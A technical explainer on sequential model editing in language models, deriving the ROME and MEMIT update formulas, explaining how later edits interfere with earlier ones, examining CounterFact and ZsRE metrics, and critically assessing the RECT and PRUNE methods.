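# RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit: Protecting Earlier Edits When a Language Model Is Edited Repeatedly

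## How sequential edits interfere in a weight matrix

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing particular facts in a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights, without retraining it. It is useful because facts go out of date, models learn some facts wrongly, and retraining a large model to correct a few errors is too expensive. The most studied methods compute a small matrix, the update Δ, and add it to an existing weight matrix. A single update can be very precise, but sequential editing applies many updates to the same model, one at a time or in batches. Later updates damage the facts that earlier ones wrote, then facts that nobody meant to change. Eventually they damage the model's ability to produce language at all, a state researchers call collapse.

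Three methods from 2024 try to prevent this. RECT (January) keeps only some entries of each update. PRUNE (May) limits how unevenly the edited matrix stretches its inputs. AlphaEdit (October) confines updates to directions that general text hardly uses. All three build on two older editors, ROME and MEMIT, and the damage they address follows from the algebra of those editors' updates.

### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

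A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, the hidden state, for each one. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the hidden state by one weight matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second weight matrix, W, to get the output. Editing methods change W. Its input is called the key k and its output the value v, so v = Wk.

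The names "key" and "value" come from linear associative memory, a mathematical model of memory from 1972. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treated W as this kind of memory. For any list of keys and the values they should produce, some matrix maps the keys to the values with the least squared error, and one can read a trained W as such a matrix. Geva and colleagues had earlier treated each neuron in the layer as a separate memory. In the linear view, every fact uses the whole matrix, and two facts do not interfere only if their keys are perpendicular.

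Meng and colleagues chose this matrix because of an experiment they called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 factual statements that it completed correctly, and added noise to the subject of each one. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored parts of the internal computation to their noise-free values to see which ones raised that probability. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, raised it by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token.

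An edit therefore takes its key from the last token of the subject. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the editor that the same paper introduced, averages the key over several short random texts that end with the subject, so that it does not depend on one context. In ROME's formula the key depends only on the subject, so two facts about the same person have the same key, although later papers often describe the key as representing the subject and relation together.

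### Finding the value, then the update

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit as fine-tuning in two steps. Its example is the false fact that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore.

The editor first finds a target value, v₁. It keeps all weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust only the vector that the model uses at the last token of "Malaysia", until the model completes the prompt with "Singapore". ROME runs this search over many versions of the prompt with random text in front. It also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Malaysia is a", because the edit should change Malaysia's capital but not the fact that Malaysia is a country.

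In the second step the editor looks for a matrix that produces v₁ at the key k₁ and changes little else. This needs no gradient descent, because the problem is linear and has an exact solution. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are preserved keys, that is, keys sampled from general text that stand for knowledge the edit should leave alone. Let C = K₀K₀ᵀ, and let r = v₁ − Wk₁ be the residual, the difference between the value the edit wants and the value the current weights give. ROME demands that the new value be exact and, subject to that, minimises the error on the preserved keys. Its update is

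Δ = r (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

This is a matrix of rank one, and it writes one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once under the name MEMIT. They stacked the new keys and values as columns of K₁ and V₁ and replaced the exact demand with a sum of two errors:

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

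The first term measures how well the matrix stores the new facts, the second how well it keeps the old ones. If the original matrix already gives the right values at the preserved keys, so that WK₀ = V₀, the second term reduces to ‖ΔK₀‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the residuals of the whole batch, the solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

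*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT with one objective, which has a preservation part and a memorisation part. The methods differ in the memorisation part, which is an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares error in MEMIT. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula is ROME's with 1 added to the denominator, so ROME writes the whole residual and MEMIT writes slightly less. MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8 in ascending order, and each layer takes an equal share of the residual that remains.

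Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so K₀ has to come from a sample. This is easier because the formula uses only the product K₀K₀ᵀ, not the keys themselves. According to the appendices of the original ROME and MEMIT papers, the samples came from ordinary Wikipedia text. For ROME, the researchers ran randomly chosen articles through the model and collected 100,000 key vectors from the tokens, whether or not a token belonged to a subject. For MEMIT, they again used 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The preserved keys therefore represent ordinary prose, and they protect a given fact only to the extent that its key resembles keys that are common in prose. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample differently, as 100,000 triples of subject, relation and object from Wikipedia, and that description has become common.

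MEMIT multiplies the average of kkᵀ over this sample by a weight, 15,000 for GPT-J, which sets how much old knowledge counts relative to new. When Meng and colleagues raised the weight, specificity and fluency improved but the edits became less effective. The combined score peaked at a weight of around 10,000.

### The shift at an earlier key

Suppose an earlier edit has left W with the right value at some key k. A later update Δ changes the output there from Wk to (W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk, so the value for the earlier fact shifts by Δk. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for general knowledge, where the disturbance is ΔK₀.

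How large the shift is depends on the overlap between the two keys. The plainest case is an exact rank-one update without the weighting by C, which is how Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, present ROME:

Δ = r k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁), and so Δk = r · (k₁ᵀk) / (k₁ᵀk₁).

For example, if an earlier fact has key (1, 0) and a later one has key (0.8, 0.6), both keys have length 1 and their inner product is 0.8. The later update adds its full residual r to the matrix's output for its own key, but it also adds 0.8r to the output for the earlier fact's key.

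Let W be the identity matrix, so that the earlier fact has the value (1, 0), and let the later edit have the residual (−1, 1). The earlier value becomes (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.8). If the first coordinate represented Paris and the second Rome, the model would now answer Rome to a question that was not part of the later edit.

The weighting by C changes the percentage, though not always for the better. If general text uses the first direction heavily, say C has the entries 4 and 1 on its diagonal, ROME steers its update away from that direction and the share falls from 80% to 38%. With the entries the other way round it rises to 110%. The preserved keys protect what is common in general text. An earlier edit benefits when its key happens to lie in those directions and otherwise does not, because the objective above contains no term for it. (AlphaEdit adds one, a penalty on changes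 at the keys of earlier edits.)

A matrix with two input dimensions could hold both facts exactly, but protecting one fact can disturb others more. In the example, the update that keeps both facts is 1.67 times as large as the plain one, and it changes the output at a third key, (0, 1), by 1.67 times the residual instead of 0.6 times.

By the end of a long sequence, a fact written at step i is off by the sum of Δk over all later updates, and no later update repairs it. Batch size, the number of facts that share one update, therefore matters a lot. The least-squares solution accounts for overlap only among facts in the same batch, which are together in K₁. An experiment with 2,000 edits applies 20 updates to each edited layer if the batch size is 100, and 2,000 if it is 1.

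The MEMIT paper's tests on GPT-J show this contrast. ROME, which has to write facts one at a time, did well up to 10 edits and deteriorated from 32 onwards. MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts in a single batch and still recalled nearly all of them. However, that result is only weak evidence about sequential editing, where MEMIT must also add one update on top of another. The formula also somewhat understates the problem, because it holds the key k fixed. When an editor changes several layers, edits to the lower layers alter the keys that reach the upper ones.

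### Earlier edits, unrelated facts, general ability

Damage to earlier edits is the most direct consequence of the formula. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT wrote 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time, the model lost some of the earlier facts, though it lost almost three times as many under ROME. Researchers can detect this loss only by retesting every edit at the end of the sequence, because tests run right after each edit would show nearly all of them in place.

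Edits disrupt unrelated facts in the same way, to the extent that their keys overlap with the edited keys. In the same experiment, the score for nearby, unedited facts declined continuously. Even a single large batch has this effect. GPT-J's score on such facts fell from 83.5% to 73.7% after MEMIT made 10,000 edits at once.

General ability, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the edited facts, needs separate tests, which the early editing papers did not run. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied four editors to three models and measured performance on eight tasks, including arithmetic word problems, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Under ROME, performance fluctuated and declined as single edits accumulated. An older method that rewrites selected neurons brought performance on every task close to zero after one edit.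 In most cases, scores also fell as more edits were combined in a single update, so editing in sequence is not the only cause of the decline.

The link between Δk and this third kind of damage is looser than for the other two. A summary depends on thousands of keys in turn, so shifts too small to flip any single fact can still add up over a long text. Edited matrices also grow in norm, which gives their output more influence on everything the model does. The experiments do show how soon the damage comes. Gupta and colleagues report that models edited with ROME or MEMIT catastrophically lose general ability after a few hundred sequential edits. Liu and colleagues ran six methods on LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100 edits, and most collapsed well before 3,000 edits, as measured by editing success alone.

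### CounterFact, ZsRE and the metrics

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to be written into the model. For example, one record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. False facts make a harder test than true ones because the model initially gives them a low probability, so it can't pass by already giving the right answer. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbours (here, other linebackers), whose position should not change. The researchers chose neighbours because their keys are probably close to the edited key, where the formula predicts the most spillover.

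ZsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is an older set of questions and answers. In the version the MEMIT paper used, the edits are real facts, and GPT-J got about a quarter of them right before editing. The paraphrases come from translating a question into another language and back. Because the control question is a random one from elsewhere in the dataset, Meng and colleagues warned that it is not a sensitive measure of damage.

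Papers commonly report three scores for both datasets. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, generalisation is success on paraphrases of it, and specificity is the share of correct or unchanged answers on facts that nobody edited. Some papers call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality". Many also give the harmonic mean of the three as an overall score. CounterFact adds two measures of the text the model generates. Fluency is the entropy of short word sequences in that text, and it drops when the model repeats itself. Consistency compares the text with Wikipedia articles that fit the new fact.

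### Why a collapsed model can score 50%

The meaning of "success" in those definitions depends on the dataset. On ZsRE, an edit succeeds if the new object is the model's top prediction out of its whole vocabulary. On CounterFact, under the original rules, it succeeds if the new object is more probable than the old one. For example, "goaltender" only has to be more probable than "linebacker", even if other words are more probable than both.

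The two rules tend to agree on a healthy model but differ widely on a ruined one. A model that has lost all connection between prompt and answer still assigns some probability to both words, and over many records the new object gets the higher probability about half the time. The other rule requires the model to pick the right token from tens of thousands, so the same model scores close to zero.

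The table below shows the difference. Each cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity, in that order, as percentages. The GPT-J figures are from Meng and colleagues' MEMIT paper, after 10,000 edits. The GPT-2 XL figures are from Fang and colleagues, after 2,000 edits with MEND, an editor that uses a trained auxiliary network to turn gradients into weight changes.

| Model and editor | CounterFact (new object beats old) | ZsRE (top prediction) |
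|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 / 17.7 / 83.5 | 26.4 / 25.8 / 27.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 / 50.4 / 50.2 | 21.0 / 19.6 / 0.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 / 88.6 / 73.7 | 96.7 / 89.7 / 26.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 | 22.2 / 31.3 / 24.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 50.8 / 50.8 / 49.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

The two columns describe separate runs with different facts, so they do not score the same damaged model twice. Even so, the MEND row is hard to interpret any other way. Its CounterFact numbers fit the pattern expected from a model that no longer responds to the prompt. All three scores compare the same two objects, so if the prompt makes no difference, every record that passes on efficacy also passes on the paraphrases and fails on the neighbours. Efficacy and generalisation should then be equal, and efficacy and specificity should add up to 100, both of which are true of the MEND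 row.

GPT-J collapses under ROME, although the left-hand column can suggest an improvement. Its efficacy rises from 15.2% to 50.2%, and its overall score more than doubles, from 22.4 to 50.3. High efficacy doesn't rule out collapse either. Plain fine-tuning on the same 10,000 CounterFact edits reached 99.4% efficacy, but fluency fell from 622 to 294, and Meng and colleagues reported that the model completely failed to generate text.

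The pairwise rule is still widely used. *HiEdit* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan, and Gupta and colleagues all apply it to CounterFact. Gupta and colleagues report MEMIT scores of 49.7, 49.3 and 51.3 on LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 sequential edits, which are at the floor of the scale. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) keeps the rule but counts a model as collapsed once its overall score drops to 60 or below, a threshold that makes sense only because the scale effectively ends near 50. Liu and colleagues switched to top predictions for both datasets, so a CounterFact efficacy of 50% in their results would mean that the model gives the new answer half the time.

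## January 2024: RECT keeps only the largest relative weight changes

Gu and colleagues first posted their study of how editing affects general abilities on 9 January 2024 and revised it three times, the last time on 4 October. The final version contains both evidence of damage and a remedy, RECT (RElative Change in weighT). RECT was probably added in one of the revisions, because *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PRUNE in May, lists the study among those that proposed no way to preserve general abilities. The two papers share four authors, so an oversight is unlikely.

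### Eight tasks before and after editing

Gu and colleagues tested four editors: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN (knowledge neurons). KN uses gradients to find the neurons most closely linked to a fact, then adds scaled word vectors to the matching rows of the weight matrix. KN and ROME write one fact per update, so the researchers used them for sequences of single edits. They ran MEND and MEMIT, which also accept batches, on single batches of increasing size and on sequences of batches. They drew the edits at random from ZsRE and applied them to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2.

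Each model then attempted the eight tasks below. The prompts contained an instruction and a problem, but no solved examples.

| Task | Dataset | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic reasoning | GSM8K | Share of problems solved |
| Language inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | RTE | Accuracy, two choices |
| Open-domain question answering | Natural Questions | Exact match with the reference answer |
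| Closed-domain question answering | BoolQ | Exact match, yes or no |
| Dialogue | MuTual | Best reply picked from four |
| Summarisation | SAMSum | Word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE) |
| Finding names in text | CoNLL03 | F1, which combines precision and recall |
| Sentiment analysis | SST2 | Accuracy, two choices |

Four of these tasks offer a fixed set of answers, so random guessing would score 50% on three of them and 25% on the dialogue task. The near-zero scores after a single KN edit, which changed less than 1% of the parameters, are far below chance and suggest that the model no longer produced any of the permitted answers. However, the prompts for BoolQ and SST2 asked for one exact word, so a model that still understood the text but ignored the instruction would lose those points too.

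### Weight changes over 15 edits

ROME did its damage more gradually, which makes it better suited to a search for the cause. Gu and colleagues examined how its updates changed the weights of GPT-2 XL. For each entry of the matrix they divided the change by the original weight and took the absolute value:

δ = |ΔW / W|.

ΔW is the update, written Δ elsewhere. For example, if a weight moves from 0.50 to 0.55, δ is 0.10. They averaged the figures for one edit over 100 random edits. They also added up the absolute changes of all entries, which gives the Manhattan distance.

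| Edits | Entries with δ above 0.077 | Entries with δ above 0.171 | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 9,079 |
| 5 | 49.2% | 28.9% | 27,072 |
| 10 | 67.4% | 46.2% | 52,245 |
| 15 | 72.8% | 52.2% | 63,248 |

The two thresholds were chosen so that 20% and 10% of entries exceed them after one edit, which is why the first row has round numbers. After 15 edits, nearly three quarters of the entries had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size. The Manhattan distance rose about sevenfold. Fifteen equally large updates in the same direction would have raised it fifteenfold, and fifteen unrelated ones perhaps four- or fivefold. If the updates were similar in size, they reinforced one another somewhat more than they would by chance, as expected for facts with overlapping keys.

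Gu and colleagues concluded that editing changes the original weights too much and makes the model overfit to the edited facts. Overfitting usually means matching the training examples, noise included, and doing badly on new ones. Here the edits serve as the training examples, and the model does badly on unrelated tasks such as summarization and arithmetic. In their account, each update makes the model overfit slightly, and the effect accumulates over a sequence of edits until it impairs general ability.

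The evidence for this diagnosis is weak. Weight change and task damage both grow with the number of edits, but so would anything else that accumulates, including the interference at other keys that follows from the update formula. The researchers also suggested, based on the figures for a single edit, that an update "might be quite sparse", with a few important entries and many minor ones. They saw the same pattern in a plot of the absolute changes.

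The ratios alone cannot establish a sparse structure, because δ is high wherever the original weight is close to zero. If W and ΔW were unrelated sets of normally distributed random numbers, with no sparse structure, the threshold for the top 10% would be 2.05 times the threshold for the top 20%. In the measured data it is 2.2 times.

### The algorithm, with four weights

RECT treats the entries with the highest δ as the substance of an edit and the others as minor contributions that it can discard. It works on the output of an existing editor:

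1. Run the editor, for example ROME or MEMIT, to get the update ΔW.
2. Compute δ for every entry.
3. Keep the k% of entries with the highest δ at their full value, and set all the others to zero.
4. Add the result to W.

The procedure uses only the two matrices and needs no training or sample text. It does not scale up the surviving entries to compensate for the missing ones, so the edit usually falls somewhat short of its target value.

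Four weights are enough to show how the selection works. Let k be 50%.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| ΔW | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| δ | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| ΔW after RECT | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0 |
| New weight | 1.0 | 0.13 | 2.30 | 0.5 |

RECT drops the change of 0.05 and keeps the smaller change of 0.03, because 0.03 is 30% of its original weight of 0.1, while 0.05 is 5% of its original weight of 1.0. A rule based on absolute size would have kept entries 1 and 3.

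Later papers sometimes confuse the two rules. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) describes RECT as zeroing out "small-magnitude entries" of the update, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same words. Implementing RECT from those descriptions would produce a different method. The relative rule favours weights that start near zero, where a tiny change gives a high δ, and it can discard substantial changes to large weights.

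It is unclear whether selecting changes by relative size works better than selecting them by absolute size. Gu and colleagues introduce δ as an indicator of importance "to some extent" and do not compare the two. There is some reason to doubt the relative rule, because an update shifts the output at a key k by ΔWk, which does not include the original weight. In the example, if all four inputs equal 1, entry 1 contributes 0.05 to this shift and entry 2 only 0.03, whatever the original weights were.

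### Keeping 40% of the entries, or 20%

Gu and colleagues applied RECT to ROME and MEMIT on all three models. When they kept the top 40% of entries, the edits retained more than 94% of the full update's efficacy and generalisation, and specificity improved. Keeping only the top 20% could hurt editing performance, which they attribute to losing entries the edit needed.

They compared RECT with two other ways of reducing an update to 40% of its entries. One chose the entries at random, and the other compressed the update with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. RECT preserved the edits better than either, and it avoids the computation that PCA requires.

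The random baseline is easy to beat. Keeping a random 40% of the entries produces, on average, only 40% of the intended change at the edited key. RECT should produce more because it favours larger changes, since δ rises with the size of the change. Its advantage shows that the choice of entries matters for storing the fact. The researchers attribute the gain in specificity to discarding noise, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because a smaller update disturbs other facts less even when nothing in it is noise. Meng and colleagues also warned that specificity on ZsRE is an insensitive measure.

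Gu and colleagues report results on general ability for GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the three models. The regularised models did better than the unregularised ones on most tasks, including summarisation and both kinds of question answering, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. They present these results as graphs and give no summary number to compare with the 94% for editing.

The more entries Gu and colleagues set to zero, the better the model kept its general abilities. But editing performance fell at 20%, which they describe on their conference poster as a trade-off between editing and downstream performance. The pattern suggests that general ability benefits mainly from making the update smaller, regardless of which entries are kept. A direct test would multiply the whole update by a constant below 1 and compare the result with a RECT update of equal size, but the study's baselines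 do not include a uniformly scaled update.

### Interference that RECT cannot detect

RECT's calculation uses only W and ΔW. But the damage to an earlier fact depends on that fact's key, so RECT cannot detect whether an entry it keeps overwrites an earlier edit.

If the four weights above form one row of W, they produce one coordinate of the output. For an earlier fact with the key (0, 1, 1, 0), the full update shifts that coordinate by 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33. RECT keeps exactly those two changes, so the shift is still 0.33. For a fact with the key (1, 0, 0, 1), RECT reduces the shift from 0.06 to zero.

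RECT can also create interference where there was none. At the key (3, −5, 0, 0), the full update contributes 3 × 0.05 − 5 × 0.03 = 0, so the two changes cancel and the update doesn't affect the earlier fact. RECT removes the first change and keeps the second, which leaves a shift of −0.15.

This matters because ROME and MEMIT use the preserved keys to compute their updates, and part of the protection they give to general text comes from such cancellations between entries. A ROME update has rank one, so it has no effect on any key perpendicular to one particular direction. This is no longer generally true after RECT deletes entries in an uneven pattern. The smaller update may still do less harm on average, which would fit the improved specificity, but it does not guarantee that any given fact is preserved.

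### Many small updates still add up

RECT's other weakness is that it limits how many entries each update changes but keeps no record of earlier updates and sets no limit on their sum. If every update changed 40% of the entries and the selections were independent, five updates together would change about 92% of the matrix. In practice the selections probably overlap, because RECT tends to keep changes to weights near zero, so successive updates would change many of the same entries.

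*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves a limit on the norm of the edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an editor ignores earlier edits and the residuals stay bounded, each update's norm stays below some constant c, so after t edits the matrix's norm is at most its original norm plus ct. The same limit holds with RECT, because setting entries of an update to zero never increases the update's norm. But RECT does not stop the limit from growing linearly with the number of edits.

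The theorem gives a worst case, so a matrix edited with RECT may grow more slowly than the limit. The demonstration that the limit is tight uses the case in which the regulariser removes nothing. The experiments are still consistent with the theorem. When the same researchers added RECT to a version of AlphaEdit without its protection for earlier edits, it delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. *BetaEdit* likewise reports that RECT somewhat reduced the accumulated weight change but notably worsened editing performance.

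Gu and colleagues wrote that a method that works for a certain number of edits may fail for a larger number, but they did not test RECT on more edits. They also listed their reliance on ZsRE as a limitation and acknowledged that their approach was statistical and did not yet explain theoretically why edited models lose their general abilities.

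## May 2024: PRUNE limits the condition number

In May 2024, Ma and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that editing harms general ability because it raises the condition number of the edited matrix. Their method, PRUNE (Perturbation Restraint on Upper bouNd for Editing), is meant to limit that number. Unlike RECT, which trims each update separately, PRUNE works on the sum of all updates.

### Singular values and the condition number

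Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, its singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular input directions, and u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular output directions, all of length 1. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the factors by which W stretches each input direction. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

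For example, a matrix with 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere stretches the first direction fourfold and halves the second, so κ = 8. A high condition number makes it hard to recover a key from its value. Here, changing the value by 0.1 requires changing the key by 0.025 in the first direction and by 0.2 in the second.

### How far a key must move

Ma and colleagues asked a backwards question of this kind. Suppose W maps a key k to a value v, and an update changes W. How far would the key have to move for the edited matrix to produce v again? They applied a theorem from matrix perturbation theory, which limits the relative shift of the key after a single update:

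‖Δk‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ κ̂ · ‖E₁₁‖ / ‖W‖ + further terms.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, and E₁₁ is the part of the update that acts on inputs W responds to. The factor κ̂ is a variant of the condition number that depends on the edited matrix. It is at most κ/γ, where γ = 1 − κ‖E₁₁‖/‖W‖ must be positive. The main term is therefore roughly the condition number times the relative size of the update.

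If an update lowers the entry 0.5 in the example to 0.4, the update's relative size is 0.1/4, or 2.5%. Multiplying this by κ = 8 gives 20%, and dividing by γ = 0.8 gives the limit, 25%. The key for the value (0, 1) moves by the full 25%, from (0, 2) to (0, 2.5). If the update instead lowers the entry 4 to 3.9, the limit is still 25%, but the key for the value (1, 0) moves by only 2.6%.

A bound like this is only an upper limit on the damage, so the actual damage can stay constant while the bound rises, and lowering the bound guarantees an improvement only in the worst cases. The theorem also covers only a single edit, and Ma and colleagues infer from it that each later edit does more harm and that the harm accumulates.

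There are three further gaps between the theorem and an edited model:

- The model does not move its keys to compensate for an edit. The rest of the network receives a shifted value, and that shift is the update times the key, which does not involve κ.
- The theorem takes k to be the shortest key that produces v. W has more inputs than outputs, so infinitely many keys produce the same value, and a real key need not be the shortest.
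- The largest singular value cancels out. Since κ/‖W‖ is 1 divided by the smallest singular value, the main term depends only on the size of the update and on W's weakest direction. If the entry 4 in the example becomes 40, κ rises from 8 to 80, but the relative size of the update falls from 2.5% to 0.25%, and the bound stays at 25%.

The third gap matters most because Ma and colleagues found that the smallest singular value hardly changed during editing. Almost all the growth in κ came from the largest singular value, and for updates of constant size, that growth does not raise the bound.

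*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by four of PRUNE's five authors, also shows that a stable condition number is not enough. Its method multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the outputs, instead of adding an update to W. This leaves every singular value, and therefore κ, unchanged. But multiplying W by −1 also leaves κ unchanged while reversing every output, so the method still needs a penalty on changed outputs at the preserved keys, much like MEMIT's.

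### Growth over 200 edits

Ma and colleagues tracked the condition number of the edited matrices in LLaMA-2 as they applied CounterFact edits one at a time with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. It rose rapidly with all three editors. To find the source, they added up the updates and computed the largest singular value of the sum.

| Editor | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
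| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

They explain the growth with an extreme case. If an editor made the same edit N times with the same update, the sum would be N times that update, and its largest singular value would be N times as large. They call this accumulation "editing overfitting". However, ROME would not normally behave this way, because after the first edit the matrix already gives the desired value, so the residual, and therefore the next update, should be close to zero.

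The MEMIT row suggests a different cause. The figure rises by about 912 between 100 and 200 edits. Even if all hundred updates pointed in the same direction, their largest singular values would have to average at least 9.1, which is more than the first ten updates produced together. The updates apparently grow once the model is damaged, perhaps because a distorted matrix leaves larger residuals to correct. Later edits would then do more harm because they are larger, regardless of the condition number.

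Ma and colleagues also plotted the condition number against task performance and found that a steep rise in the condition number often coincided with a rapid decline in performance. The link is weaker across editors. After 10 edits with MEND, the sum was only 14.08, but LLaMA-2's task performance had already fallen sharply. With ROME, the sum was slightly larger after 100 edits, about when the decline in performance became noticeable. The comparison is rough because the task scores come from edits on ZsRE, while the sums come from edits on CounterFact.

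### Shrinking the largest singular values

PRUNE takes the original matrix W and the sum of the updates, and works as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of both. Let σmax be the largest singular value of W.
2. Leave every singular value σ̂ of the sum alone if it is no larger than σmax. Replace each larger one with log_α(σ̂) − log_α(σmax) + σmax.
3. Rebuild the sum from its original directions and the new singular values, and add it to W.

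Ma and colleagues shrink the sum rather than the edited matrix because shrinking the edited matrix would also damage what W contained before editing.

If σmax is 10 and α is 2, ROME's value of 57.61 after 200 edits becomes log₂(5.761) + 10 = 12.53, so the updates' component in that direction shrinks to 22% of its size. MEMIT's 935 becomes 16.55, less than 2% of its size. A component of 9 would stay the same because it is below σmax.

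The base α controls how strongly PRUNE restrains large singular values. Ma and colleagues used 1.2 for ROME on LLaMA-2, 1.5 for ROME on LLaMA-3, and e (about 2.72) for MEMIT on both. In the example, a base of 1.2 would reduce 57.61 only to 19.6. A small base can also enlarge singular values that are slightly above σmax, which happens with a base of 1.2 when σmax is below about 5.5.

The PRUNE paper also tests a linear rule that halves the excess over σmax, which would turn 935 into 472.5 in the example. This rule helped on GPT-2 XL, but noticeably less than the logarithm when there were many edits.

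### Are the large directions redundant?

Like RECT, PRUNE does not use keys. If it shrinks the updates to 22% of their size along the direction of an earlier fact's key, 22% of the fact's own edit remains, along with 22% of any interference from later edits. Ma and colleagues argue that the largest singular values often contain redundant overfitting, so shrinking them should not affect the new facts.

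As evidence, "Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing" reports a test in which LLaMA-2 was edited 200 times with ROME. The test examined the first 100 edited facts, which the model was most likely to have forgotten. For each fact, it compared the value right after the edit with the value that the final matrix gave for the same key. In a two-dimensional PCA plot, the two sets of values were far apart without PRUNE and close together with it.

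This shows that PRUNE removes a large distortion, but not that the removed component was redundant. Any method that strongly shrank an oversized update would bring the values back. The plot also omits the unedited matrix, which would show how close the values are without any edit.

Later findings suggest that the large directions do carry the edits. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), Youssef and colleagues found that edited information was concentrated in the dominant singular directions of the edited matrix, and that removing those directions could undo the edits. They also cite AdaEdit, a 2025 method that edits well while keeping only the largest entries of an update's top singular vectors. Neither result would be expected if those directions held mainly redundant information.

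### Results with three editors

Ma and colleagues tested PRUNE with ROME, MEMIT and MEND on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters). They measured general ability on four of the tasks that Gu and colleagues had used: arithmetic reasoning, summarisation, open-domain question answering and language inference. They edited one fact at a time, even with MEMIT, and applied PRUNE only once in the main experiments.

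PRUNE's clearest gain was with MEMIT on LLaMA-2. After 100 ZsRE edits, the model's performance on the four tasks stayed close to the unedited model's with PRUNE, but fell almost to zero without it. PRUNE helped much less with MEND. MEND alone degraded the model sharply after 10 edits, and adding PRUNE preserved the model's abilities until about 20. Ma and colleagues concluded that the underlying editor limits how much PRUNE can preserve.

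They also used ROME to edit LLaMA-2 on ConceptEdit, a dataset of changes to concept definitions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for ROME alone, then for ROME with PRUNE.

| Edits | Efficacy | Specificity | Arithmetic reasoning | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.15 / 75.66 | 35.68 / 71.70 | 75.13 / 89.38 | 24.70 / 63.54 |
| 50 | 55.42 / 56.51 | 19.94 / 73.16 | 20.67 / 85.15 | 0.70 / 50.52 |
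| 100 | 28.25 / 46.22 | 5.68 / 64.06 | 12.29 / 90.78 | 0 / 53.17 |
| 200 | 10.14 / 35.82 | 5.31 / 46.65 | 0 / 72.90 | 0 / 46.15 |

PRUNE more than triples efficacy after 200 edits, but nearly two thirds of the edits still fail. It protects unrelated knowledge better than it protects the edits, as one would expect if it shrinks both the interference and the edits.

The reasoning prompt includes a hint before it asks for the answer, which probably explains why a model of this size scores 90%. From 50 edits onwards, the model with PRUNE scores close to 50% on language inference, about what guessing would achieve. Unlike the model without PRUNE, it still produces permitted answers, but its scores don't show that it can still tell whether one sentence follows from another.

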